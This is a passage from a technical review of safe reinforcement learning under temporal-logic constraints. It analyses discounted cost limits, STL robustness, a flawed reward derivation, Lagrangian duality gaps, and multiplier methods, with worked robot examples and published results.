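Dividing the number of unsafe steps by the length of the run gives a fraction that is easy to misread. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement that a whole trajectory be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ with a limit on the average over time. Meeting this limit is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original requirement. A robot that spends one step in every hundred in a forbidden area is safe 99% of the time, but it never completes a safe run of 100 steps. To recover the original requirement over a fixed horizon, the designer has to tighten the limit.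 For a run of 100 steps, an unsafe fraction of at most $\delta/100$ is enough.

Quint and colleagues' results depend on how cost is measured. They trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on 12 Safety Gym tasks, with and without the automaton state in the networks' input. Adding the state reduced the total cost over training in 11 tasks. They report that it gave both a higher return and a lower cost in 6. In their figures, that count is 6 if cost means the total over training, but only 4 if it means violations in the last 25 episodes.

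They also tried to make the cost less sparse. If the agent pays only on a violation, it gets no warning as it approaches one. Their remedy adds a shaping term,

$$c'_t=c_t+\beta\big(\gamma\,\Phi(q_t)-\Phi(q_{t-1})\big),\qquad \Phi(q)=\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{\mathbb{E}[\text{steps from } q \text{ to a violation}]/b},$$

where $b$ is a baseline and $\beta$ sets the size of the term. If $b$ is 40 steps, $\Phi$ is a half when the next violation is 40 steps away on average, and a quarter when it is 80 steps away. Moving closer to a violation costs something, and backing away earns a refund. Over a run of $T$ steps with discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\beta(\gamma^T\Phi(q_T)-\Phi(q_0))$. The shaping therefore has little effect on which policy is cheapest, but it shifts the total. A designer who uses it for learning should still compare the unshaped cost with $d$.

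### Late violations under a discount

With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 has a weight of $0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$. An agent can therefore break the rule at step 500 in every run and still meet a limit of $d=0.01$ on the discounted one-off cost. The same is true of any step from 459 onwards. If a run has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, the discounted cost is the probability that the violation comes before the run stops. That is a reasonable measure when runs do stop at random like this, but a delivery robot with a fixed 1,000-step shift does not. Discounting also lets the agent lower its cost by postponing a violation instead of preventing it.

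*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the effect of discounting. It gives each unsafe state a cost of $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe state a cost of $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$, and requires the expected total over steps 0 to $T$ to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe states to $\delta$, so the violation probability is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, the violation probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which is small only if the run is short compared with $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

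The paper also gives a correction that restores the guarantee, equivalent to limiting the discounted count $J_C$ to $\delta\gamma^T$. For $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=500$, this limit is about 0.00007. It is safe for late violations but extremely strict about early ones, allowing a violation at step 0 in only about one run in 15,000.

A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. At $\gamma=0.9999$, a violation at step 500 still has a weight of 0.95. For LTL rules in general, *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses a return whose discount depends on the automaton state. This return approaches the satisfaction probability as $\gamma$ goes to 1, but training has to use a fixed $\gamma$ below 1.

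Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that learning becomes slower and less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that how close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the environment, which the agent does not know. For endless tasks they use the average reward per step instead. Their method covers only rules that no finite beginning can violate, such as returning to the dock infinitely often, so it cannot handle "never collide". It also has no limit $d$. It first maximises the satisfaction probability, then chooses the policy with the highest average reward among those that achieve that maximum.

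### Robustness

The robustness $\rho$ of an STL formula follows from its parts. For an inequality $h(x)\le b$, it is the margin $b-h(x)$. The other rules are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi,t)&=-\rho(\varphi,t),\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,t)&=\min\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\},\\
\rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,t)&=\max\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\},\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t'),\\
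\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t').
\end{aligned}$$

The score for "always" is the lowest score at any time step, and the score for "eventually" is the highest. For example, the earlier rule requires visits to both the negative region ($-2.5$ to 0) and the positive region (0 to 2.5) in any four consecutive steps, and it could be applied to the positions $-0.5$, $0.5$, $1.0$ and $1.5$.

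1. The margin for being in the negative region is the smaller of $x+2.5$ and $-x$. At the four positions it is $0.5$, $-0.5$, $-1.0$ and $-1.5$. "Eventually" takes the largest, $0.5$.
2. The margin for the positive region is the smaller of $x$ and $2.5-x$, which gives $-0.5$, $0.5$, $1.0$ and $1.0$. The largest is $1.0$.
3. "And" takes the smaller of the two results, so the window has a robustness of $0.5$.

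If the system next moves to $0.2$, the new window is $0.5$, $1.0$, $1.5$, $0.2$. Its best margin for the negative region is $-0.2$, which means the system missed that region by a distance of $0.2$ and the window fails. "Always" takes the smaller of the two windows' values, so the run has a robustness of $-0.2$.

A positive value also measures how much the run can change and still satisfy the formula. If the robustness is 0.5, every position can shift by any distance less than 0.5. This interpretation works when all the inequalities use the same unit. If one is in metres and another in degrees, the minimum compares distances with angles, and changing the units can change which policy has the higher robustness.

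As policies A and B showed, a large margin in some runs can offset failures in others, so a minimum on expected robustness does not limit the failure rate. The same thing happened in the F-16 simulations in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026), which compared two filters that adjust a trained agent's throttle commands. In the hardest test, the aircraft had to stay within 2% of its target speed for the last 5 seconds. Mean robustness was 0.017 with both filters, but the aircraft met the requirement in 15 of 20 runs with one and 19 of 20 with the other.

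*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proved, for "eventually" formulas and under several assumptions about the system, that a policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. This result covers only the best policy, but a constraint also has to separate acceptable from unacceptable policies among those ranked lower.

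Robustness can still be useful as a training signal. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) trained an agent on a grid of 16 cells to visit two regions in every stretch of three steps. After 2,000 episodes, the policy trained with a reward based on robustness obeyed the rule in 93.6% of test runs, compared with 73.2% for the policy trained with a reward based on satisfaction. They explain the difference by noting that robustness rises as the agent gets closer to compliance, whereas satisfaction stays at zero until the agent complies.

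### The STL reward and its missing logarithm

Satisfaction and robustness are minima or maxima over a whole run, but a critic learns sums of per-step rewards. Aksaray and colleagues proposed a way to convert the former into the latter, and Ikemoto and Ushio built their constraint on it. For a formula $G_{[0,K_e]}\varphi$, let $y_k$ be 1 if the window ending at step $k$ satisfies $\varphi$ and 0 otherwise. The run satisfies the formula exactly when every $y_k$ is 1, so the satisfaction probability is $\mathbb{E}[\min_k y_k]$.

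First, a smooth formula called log-sum-exp replaces the minimum:

$$\min_k y_k\;\approx\;-\frac1\beta\log\sum_k e^{-\beta y_k}.$$

For $n$ windows, the right-hand side is never too high and is too low by at most $\frac1\beta\log n$. Ikemoto and Ushio use $\beta=100$ and have 901 windows in their two-region task, so the error is at most 0.07 and this step is sound.

Second, the derivation drops the logarithm and the factor $\frac1\beta$, on the grounds that the logarithm is an increasing function and $\beta$ is a constant:

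$$\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac1\beta\log\sum_k e^{-\beta y_k}\Big]\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k e^{-\beta y_k}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a sum, so each step can have its own reward, $R_{STL}=-e^{-\beta y_k}$. The reward is $-1$ for a violated window and nearly zero for a satisfied one.

The second step is wrong because an increasing function preserves the order of individual runs, but not necessarily the order of averages over runs. Suppose the agent can choose between a policy that violates exactly one window in every run and a policy that violates ten windows in half of its runs and none in the rest.

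| | One window, every run | Ten windows, half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average with the logarithm | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Average without the logarithm | −1 | −5 |

With the logarithm, the better policy has the higher score. Without it, training selects the policy that never satisfies the formula.

Aksaray and colleagues state a theorem that their method loses at most about $\frac1\beta\log n$ in satisfaction probability compared with the best policy. In this example the bound would be 0.07, but the actual loss is 0.5, and no value of $\beta$ reduces it. Venkataraman and colleagues repeat the step in their appendix, and so do Ikemoto and Ushio.

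The error is harmless if some policy satisfies the formula in every run, because that policy is best for the expressions on both sides of the arrow. It matters when noise makes some violations unavoidable, or when the constraint is set to allow some. "Eventually" formulas have the opposite problem, because their reward counts satisfied windows. A policy that satisfies 100 windows in 5% of its runs and none in the rest scores five times as much as one that satisfies a single window in every run, although the formula requires only one.

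The flaw also affects the comparison on the 16-cell grid, because both rewards used there come from the same derivation. With $\beta=50$, the robustness version gives a penalty of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, to a window that fails by 0.5. Training on it therefore mostly teaches the agent to avoid the worst failures, which is different from maximising the average robustness.

### What a threshold of −40 permits

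Ikemoto and Ushio require the expected discounted sum of STL rewards to be at least $-40$ in the two-region task. Reversing the sign gives an ordinary cost constraint, $J_C\le d$ with $d=40$, where $J_C$ is the expected discounted sum of costs and each violated window has a cost of 1 before discounting. The discount factor is 0.99 and the sum runs over steps 0 to 1,000, so a robot that violates every window has a total discounted cost of about 100.

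Suppose a robot complies until step 299 and violates every window from step 300 onwards. The violations cost

$$\sum_{k=300}^{1000}0.99^k\approx4.9.$$

It breaks 700 of the formula's 901 windows and uses about an eighth of the limit.

The start of the run adds much more to the sum. The formula's first complete window ends at step 99, so the robot has until then to visit both regions. But the sum begins at step 0, when the window contains only copies of the starting position, which is outside both regions. Each step therefore adds 1, almost undiscounted, until the robot has visited both. The four cases below include this amount.

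| Behaviour in every run | $J_C$ | Within the limit of 40? | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits both regions by step 40, complies to the end | 33.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Visits both by step 40, violates every window from step 300 | 38.0 | Yes | No |
| Visits both by step 80, complies to the end | 55.2 | No | Yes |
| Never visits either region | 100.0 | No | No |

The limit is too strict at the start and too loose later on. A robot that takes more than 50 steps to complete its first visits exceeds the limit whatever it does afterwards, while one that is quick at the start can stop patrolling before a third of the run is over and still stay within the limit.

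The formula in Ikemoto and Ushio's other task requires the robot to enter one of the regions by step 450 and stay for 50 steps. The constraint requires its discounted rewards to total at least 35, with a reward of 1 for each satisfied window before discounting. If the robot stays until the run ends at step 500, it must arrive by about step 53 to reach that total, almost 400 steps before the formula's deadline.

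The user tunes the threshold as a setting, and the success rate is measured separately. The success rate rose during training along with the STL reward, so the reward does push the agent towards compliance. But the user cannot choose the threshold from a target such as success in 95% of runs. To allow this, the agent could receive a single undiscounted cost at the first complete window that fails, with a flag in its input to show whether it has already received that cost.

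### Several rules in one budget

Zhang and colleagues' PPO-LTL handles a list of driving rules. A monitor follows each rule's automaton and emits a cost $c^{(i)}_t$ when it sees a transition linked to a violation. The method multiplies each cost by a fixed weight $w_i$, which is larger for safety-critical rules, and adds them up:

$$c_t=\sum_i w_i\,c^{(i)}_t,\qquad d=\sum_i w_i\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the limit for rule $i$, and $d$ is the limit on the total. If only the total is limited, a policy can exceed the limit for one rule by breaking another less often. Suppose a collision has a weight of 10 and a limit of 0.01 per run, and leaving the lane has a weight of 1 and a limit of 0.5. The joint limit is $10\times0.01+0.5=0.6$. A car that never leaves its lane can then collide in 6% of its runs, six times the limit for collisions, and still meet the joint limit.

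The weights are also hard to justify. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin object to additive costs in general because it is hard to quantify how bad one kind of harm is compared with another. Separate constraints avoid this problem because each rule keeps its own limit. Zhang and colleagues use the single budget in their problem statement and convergence proof, but their description of the algorithm gives each rule its own limit and multiplier.

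The scale of the limit is unclear too. Their theory multiplies the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a weighted average cost per step, but their experiments report the average total cost per episode. In the CARLA driving tests, the stricter of two versions has a limit of 0.02, which allows one violation of weight 1 in every 50 episodes if it is a total per episode, but a discounted total of 2 in each episode if it is an average per step with $\gamma=0.99$.

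For rules with a goal, PPO-LTL keeps the cost elevated until the agent reaches the goal, which acts as a time penalty. If the cost is 0.1 per step until the agent arrives, its undiscounted total is 0.1 times the number of steps to arrival, or 0.1 times the length of the run if the agent never arrives. Suppose runs last up to 1,000 steps. A car that always arrives at step 300 has a cost of 30. A car that arrives at step 50 in 90% of runs, and never arrives in the other 10%, has an average cost of $0.9\times5+0.1\times100=14.5$. If the limit is 20, the second car satisfies the constraint and the first violates it, even though only the first always arrives.

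Discounting at 0.99 makes late arrival almost indistinguishable from failure, because the total cost is 9.5 for arriving at step 300 and 10 for never arriving. The penalty can also encourage breaking other rules. If a collision ends the run and adds a cost of 5, a car with 200 steps left can reduce its total cost by 15 by crashing, since driving on would add 20. Using a single cost of 1 at the end of every run that misses the goal, including runs cut short by a crash, removes this incentive. The limit for the arrival rule then becomes a limit on the probability of not arriving.

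## The Lagrange multiplier and when it solves the constrained problem

Once a rule has a cost and a limit, training has to serve two numbers at once, the expected reward and the expected cost. The Lagrangian combines them into one:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

A policy loses $\lambda$ points for each unit of cost above the limit and gains $\lambda$ points for each unit below it.

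Suppose that for each policy we pick the multiplier that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, a larger $\lambda$ always lowers $L$ further, so there is no lowest value. If the policy meets the limit, $\lambda=0$ is the worst choice and leaves $L=J_R$. A search for the policy with the best worst case therefore rejects every policy that breaks the limit and ranks the others by reward. This is the constrained problem, written as a max-min problem:

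$$P^*=\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Lagrangian methods solve the problem in the opposite order. They fix $\lambda$, find the best policy for it, and then look for the $\lambda$ that makes this best score as low as possible:

$$D^*=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,g(\lambda),\qquad g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This order is convenient because, for a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant and the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. The outer search is also easy, since $g$ is a convex function of one variable. But the two orders can give different values. A policy within the limit has $L\ge J_R$ for every $\lambda$, so $D^*$ is at least $P^*$. The difference $D^*-P^*$ is the duality gap.

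### A risky route and a safe route

A delivery robot can take a risky route, which earns 10 and breaks the rule with probability 0.3, or a safe route, which earns 6 and never breaks it. The limit is $d=0.1$. If the robot takes the risky route in a share $p$ of its runs,

$$J_R=6+4p,\qquad J_C=0.3p.$$

The limit allows $p\le\tfrac13$, so the best policy takes the risky route one time in three and earns $P^*=7.33$.

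With a multiplier, the risky route scores $10-0.2\lambda$ and the safe route $6+0.1\lambda$. The scores are equal at $\lambda^*=13.33$.

| $\lambda$ | Risky route | Safe route | Best choice | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Always risky | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | Always risky | 8 |
| 13.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 | Any mixture | 7.33 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | Always safe | 8 |

The minimum of $g$ is 7.33, which equals $P^*$, so there is no duality gap. If the robot must take the same route on every run, only the safe route meets the limit, and $P^*$ falls to 6. The values of $g$ stay the same, because at every $\lambda$, taking one of the two routes on every run is already optimal. The duality gap is then $7.33-6=1.33$.

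The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is also the slope of the graph of the best reward against the limit. Relaxing the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best reward by 0.133, or 13.33 per unit of the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced such graphs for eight simulated robot tasks by training with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The slope differed between tasks and along the curve of a single task, so a multiplier that suits one limit can be wrong for another on the same task.

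### Why random choices close the gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy stays strictly below every limit, and the search covers all stochastic policies. This is not obvious, because $J_R$ and $J_C$ are complicated functions of the action probabilities, and such problems often have a gap.

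The proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

1. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of $\rho_\pi$. For example, $J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous states.
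2. The set of possible occupation measures is convex. If two policies have measures $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, some policy has the measure $\tfrac13\rho_1+\tfrac23\rho_2$.
3. That policy earns exactly the same mixture of the two rewards and incurs the same mixture of the two costs. The graph of the best reward against the limit therefore never lies below a straight line between two of its points, which makes it concave.
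4. A standard theorem of convex analysis says that a concave graph and a strictly feasible policy together imply a zero gap.

Suppose the risky route has two forks, and the robot must take the risky turn at both. To complete the route one time in three, the policy in the second step takes the first risky turn with probability one third and always takes the second, because only risky runs reach the second fork. Averaging the action probabilities state by state would instead give each risky turn probability one third, and the robot would complete the route only one time in nine.

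For a temporal rule, the argument applies to the product of environment and automaton, or to the state extended with a window or flags. The one-off cost for entering the trap is then a function of state and action, as the first step of the argument requires. Without that memory, the network cannot always reproduce a mixture of two policies, and the proof no longer holds. The argument also holds for undiscounted runs of fixed length if the state includes the time step. The robustness of a whole run, which is not a sum of step costs, becomes a single cost at the last step if the state includes the running minima and maxima.

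The transition probabilities must also be fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for agents that must meet the limit under the worst of several possible environments. The worst environment can change with the policy, so cost is no longer a weighted sum of one occupation measure. The counterexample has a positive duality gap, which disappears when only one environment is possible.

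### What a network can represent

With the deterministic actors of DDPG and TD3, the two-route problem has the gap of 1.33. Adding noise during training does not remove the gap if the robot runs without noise afterwards. The gap may be smaller in continuous environments. For instance, if the robot starts from a different position each time, a deterministic actor can choose the risky route from a third of the starting positions.

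PPO and SAC choose actions at random, usually from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centered on one preferred action. If any left turn leads to the risky route and any right turn to the safe one, a Gaussian can produce the one-in-three mixture. If there is a wall straight ahead, it cannot do so safely, because a Gaussian that makes both turns likely also gives some probability to driving into the wall. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the usual networks, which output a mean and sometimes a variance, cannot approximate every distribution.

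For networks that can come close to every policy, they bound the loss. Suppose that for any policy the network can match the action probabilities in every state up to a total difference of $\varepsilon$, and that no single reward or cost exceeds 1. The dual value for the network then lies at most

$$(1+\lambda_\varepsilon)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

below $P^*$, where $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier after tightening the limit by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the tightening is $100\varepsilon$. In the two-route problem, the limit is only 0.1 above the lowest possible cost, so the bound is infinite unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001. At $\varepsilon=0.0005$ it is $14.33\times0.05=0.72$, more than half of the 1.33 that the robot can gain by taking risks at all. Nobody measures $\varepsilon$ for an actual network, so in practice the bound is a reason to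 expect a small gap from a flexible network, but it does not provide a number.

A good dual value is also weak evidence about the policy. The deterministic robot has a dual value of exactly 7.33, but its best permissible reward is 6.

### Rules that leave no slack

Slater's condition is that some policy satisfies $J_C<d$. The safe route meets it with a slack of 0.1, but the condition fails for two natural ways of stating a temporal rule.

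Slater's condition requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit, so it fails by definition for two kinds of constraint, however easy or hard the task is. The first is a limit of zero, because costs are never negative. The second, which Shah and colleagues use, requires the agent to obey the formula with the highest achievable probability and earn as much reward as possible under that condition. If noise makes at least 2% of runs fail whatever the agent does, this requirement amounts to a limit of $d=0.02$ on the violation probability, and no policy can be strictly below that.

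Without slack, the gap can still be zero, but the multiplier may behave badly. The two-route problem shows this when we change the limit:

| Limit $d$ | Best reward | Multipliers that minimise $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | Everything from 0 to 13.33 |
| 0.1 | 7.33 | 13.33 |
| 0 | 6 | Everything from 13.33 upwards |

When the cost limit is zero, a suitable multiplier exists, but the set of suitable multipliers is unbounded above. An update that raises $\lambda$ after violations can never lower it, because the measured cost is never below the limit. A few violations from exploration early in training therefore raise $\lambda$ permanently.

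In other problems no multiplier is large enough. Suppose a car can choose a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, with $J_R=6+2v$ and $J_C=v^2$, and the limit is zero. The only permissible speed is 0, for a reward of 6. For any $\lambda\ge1$, however, the Lagrangian is highest at $v=1/\lambda$, so the car has a violation probability of 1% at $\lambda=10$ and 0.01% at $\lambda=100$. The Lagrangian's maximum, $6+1/\lambda$, approaches 6 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so the duality gap is zero although no finite multiplier solves the problem. No finite multiplier works because the graph of the best achievable reward against the limit is infinitely steep at zero. With finitely many states and actions, the graph consists of straight segments, so it cannot be infinitely steep there.

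Slack rules out both problems. If a policy $\pi_0$ has cost below $d$ and the gap is zero, every optimal multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{P^*-J_R(\pi_0)}{d-J_C(\pi_0)},$$

since otherwise $\pi_0$ alone would score more than $P^*$ at $\lambda^*$. With the safe route as $\pi_0$, the bound is $(7.33-6)/0.1=13.33$, which is exact here. A designer who does not know $P^*$ can put in the highest conceivable reward, 10, and get a cap of 40. With a limit of 0.01 the same calculation gives 400.

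Many algorithms need such a cap on the multiplier. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) restrict each multiplier to a range that must contain the optimal value. When they require the final policy to obey every limit exactly, their bound on the number of samples quadruples each time the slack halves. The practical remedy is to set the limit somewhat above the lowest achievable violation probability, but the designer rarely knows that probability before training, and a limit below it makes the problem impossible.

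### Finding the best policy for each multiplier

A zero gap is defined by the best policy for each $\lambda$, which training still has to find. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed error $\delta$ of the highest Lagrangian at every $\lambda$, and this error adds to the error of the result. The assumption is strong because the shortfall can grow with $\lambda$. If the robot has learned only the risky route, it falls short of the best score by $0.3\lambda-4$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 13.33. The shortfall is 26 at $\lambda=100$ and keeps growing, so no fixed $\delta$ bounds it for every $\lambda$.

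The effect was tested on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter path crossed an unsafe bridge that the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. Computing the best path exactly for each multiplier eliminated the gap, while making a single small policy update per multiplier shrank it more slowly. Merging grid cells, so that the agent could not tell neighbouring positions apart, increased the gap, and with very coarse cells the agent failed to learn the task.

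Temporal rules make this part harder, because the agent may have to complete a long sequence before it receives any signal about the rule. In a two-dimensional world with coloured regions, Shah and colleagues trained agents on a task reward plus a weighted reward for reaching the automaton's accepting state. With no reward for partial progress, the agents never reached that state, even at the best weight the researchers tried. Agents trained on the rule alone reached it 0.8 times per run on average, so the behaviour was learnable, but the task reward drew the other agents away from it. A multiplier updated in response to such violations keeps rising, even though the obstacle is exploration rather than too small a multiplier.

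### Why the policy at λ* may break the limit

Even with a zero duality gap, perfect optimisation and the exact value of $\lambda^*$, the policy can be wrong. In the courier robot example, the two pure routes and all their mixtures tie at $\lambda^*$, so a learning algorithm may return any of them. The robot breaks the rule in 30% of runs, three times the limit, if it takes the risky route, and gives up 1.33 in reward if it takes the safe one.

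Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is common. Every policy that solves the constrained problem is also optimal at $\lambda^*$, but policies that don't solve it can be optimal there too. Constrained problems often require a random policy. The unconstrained problem at $\lambda^*$ always has a deterministic solution, so in those cases a random policy and a deterministic one must be tied at $\lambda^*$.

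In one example, a robot moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. Each region has its own multiplier, which acts as a reward for being there. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both are 1, every place is worth the same and every policy is optimal, so no choice of multipliers makes the robot prefer the correct behaviour.

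Ties occur where the graph of reward against the limit is straight. Where it curves, one multiplier can be enough. For example, with a limit of 0.01, the car that chooses its speed has $\lambda^*=10$. The only optimal policy at that value is $v=0.1$, which meets the limit exactly.

SAC's entropy bonus also breaks ties. Suppose the fork is the robot's only decision and the bonus has a weight of 0.2. SAC's best policy then shifts gradually from the risky route to the safe one as $\lambda$ rises, and at $\lambda=13.8$ it takes the risky route one time in three. However, the share of risky runs is sensitive to $\lambda$, falling from 90% at $\lambda=11.9$ to 10% at $\lambda=14.8$.

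Spoor and colleagues selected the best multiplier for each limit from those they tested. With a limit of 25 on the cost per run, the average cost was 28.1 in a box-pushing task and 4.8 in a task of driving in circles. Ties could explain these gaps from the limit, but so could differences between training runs or the spacing of the tested multipliers, each about 21% larger than the one before.

A designer can also restore the mixture by storing several policies and drawing one at random before each run. Buckley and colleagues prove their guarantee for such a mixture of all the policies from training, not for any single policy. The two-route robot needs only two stored policies, with the risky one chosen with probability one third. For large networks, storing every policy from training is impractical, and averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

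### A multiplier that keeps moving after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' own solution, state augmentation, makes the multiplier an input to the policy. During training, the agent sees many values of $\lambda$ and learns the best behaviour for each. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, but the multiplier continues to change with the measured cost:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_{C,k}-d)\},$$

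where $\hat J_{C,k}$ is the average cost in period $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size.

For the two-route robot, let each run be one period and $\eta=10$. A risky run then raises $\lambda$ by 2 on average, and a safe run lowers it by 1. If $\lambda$ starts at 13, the robot takes the risky route and $\lambda$ rises to 15. The robot then takes the safe route twice, which lowers $\lambda$ to 14 and then 13, and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the risky route one time in three, although it always follows one of the two pure policies.

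The multiplier thus records how far past costs have exceeded the limit. In an actual run the cost is 0 or 1, so a violation raises $\lambda$ by 9, and the robot then takes the safe route about nine times in a row.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability 1 if a strictly feasible policy exists, costs are bounded, the cost measurements are unbiased and the agent has learned the best policy for each multiplier. The long-run reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between a measured cost and the limit. They tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, of 200,000 steps each, met all four requirements.

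A smaller step size $\eta$ tightens the bound on the loss but can lead to more rule violations while the multiplier grows. In the two-route problem $B=0.9$, so $\eta=10$ allows a loss of up to 4.05, a bound too loose to be useful, while $\eta=0.1$ allows only 0.04. But with $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $\lambda=0$, the robot makes about 667 risky runs before the multiplier reaches 13.33, and it breaks the rule in about 200 of them, when the limit would allow 67. Starting from an estimate of $\lambda^*$ avoids most of these risky runs.

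The guarantee also suits some rules better than others. A robot that neglects a region today can make up for it tomorrow, but nine cautious runs after a collision do not undo the damage, even though they keep the average within the limit. The multiplier can respond only to violations that the robot detects, so the robot needs a working monitor for as long as it is in use.

### The in-context version

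*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies a moving multiplier to agents that adapt to a new task without changing their parameters. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to imitate a teacher. Its input includes its own earlier episodes on the task, so it can improve from one episode to the next. The multiplier starts at 0 and changes after each episode in proportion to the cost minus the limit, up to a fixed maximum.

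Their agent does not learn a separate policy for each multiplier. An extra output predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the multiplier reweights the action probabilities:

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}.$$

Suppose the agent would choose an action with predicted cost 1 with probability 0.8, and an action with predicted cost 0 with probability 0.2. Setting $\lambda=2$ lowers the probability of the first action to 0.35.

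Kwon and colleagues proved that, for a given history, a higher multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action, but they note that this does not guarantee that the agent meets the limit. The prediction covers only the next step, which is a serious weakness for temporal rules. At the fork in the two-route problem, both turns have an immediate cost of 0 because any violation comes later, so the multiplier has no direct effect on the choice of route.

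The comparison used the same trained networks with a moving multiplier, a fixed multiplier, and no multiplier. DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, PointGoal and CarGoal are navigation tasks, and HalfCheetah and Ant are robots that run with a hidden speed limit.

| Task | Mean cost: none / fixed / moving | Share of episodes over the limit: none / fixed / moving |
|---|---|---|
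| DarkRoom | 3.64 / 3.47 / 3.45 | 0.209 / 0.190 / 0.180 |
| PointGoal | 10.20 / 10.17 / 9.69 | 0.139 / 0.137 / 0.137 |
| CarGoal | 14.28 / 13.29 / 11.80 | 0.201 / 0.187 / 0.164 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.89 / 3.94 / 3.59 | 0.182 / 0.180 / 0.158 |
| Ant | 3.54 / 3.49 / 4.08 | 0.210 / 0.174 / 0.184 |

The moving multiplier had the lowest mean cost in four tasks, but most of the differences are small. In Ant it did worse than the fixed multiplier on both measures, although it earned more reward. Each test lasted only 10 to 50 episodes, which is little time for a long-run average to settle, and none of the tasks had a temporal rule. The results support using the moving multiplier as a mild correction at deployment, but do not test Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee.

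### When one large multiplier is enough

If the aim is to obey the rule as reliably as possible, the exact value of $\lambda$ may not matter. Shah and colleagues measure compliance by a value $V_\pi$ that counts visits to accepting states. Each visit is worth a little less than the one before, but waiting between visits costs nothing. They require $V_\pi$ to equal its highest possible value, $V_{\max}$, and proved that one fixed multiplier is enough if there is a gap $\epsilon>0$ between $V_{\max}$ and the value of every policy that falls short of it. In that case, any

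$$\lambda>\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}$$

will do, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. The proof compares two amounts. A policy that gives up full compliance can gain at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ in reward, but it loses at least $\lambda\epsilon$, which is more.

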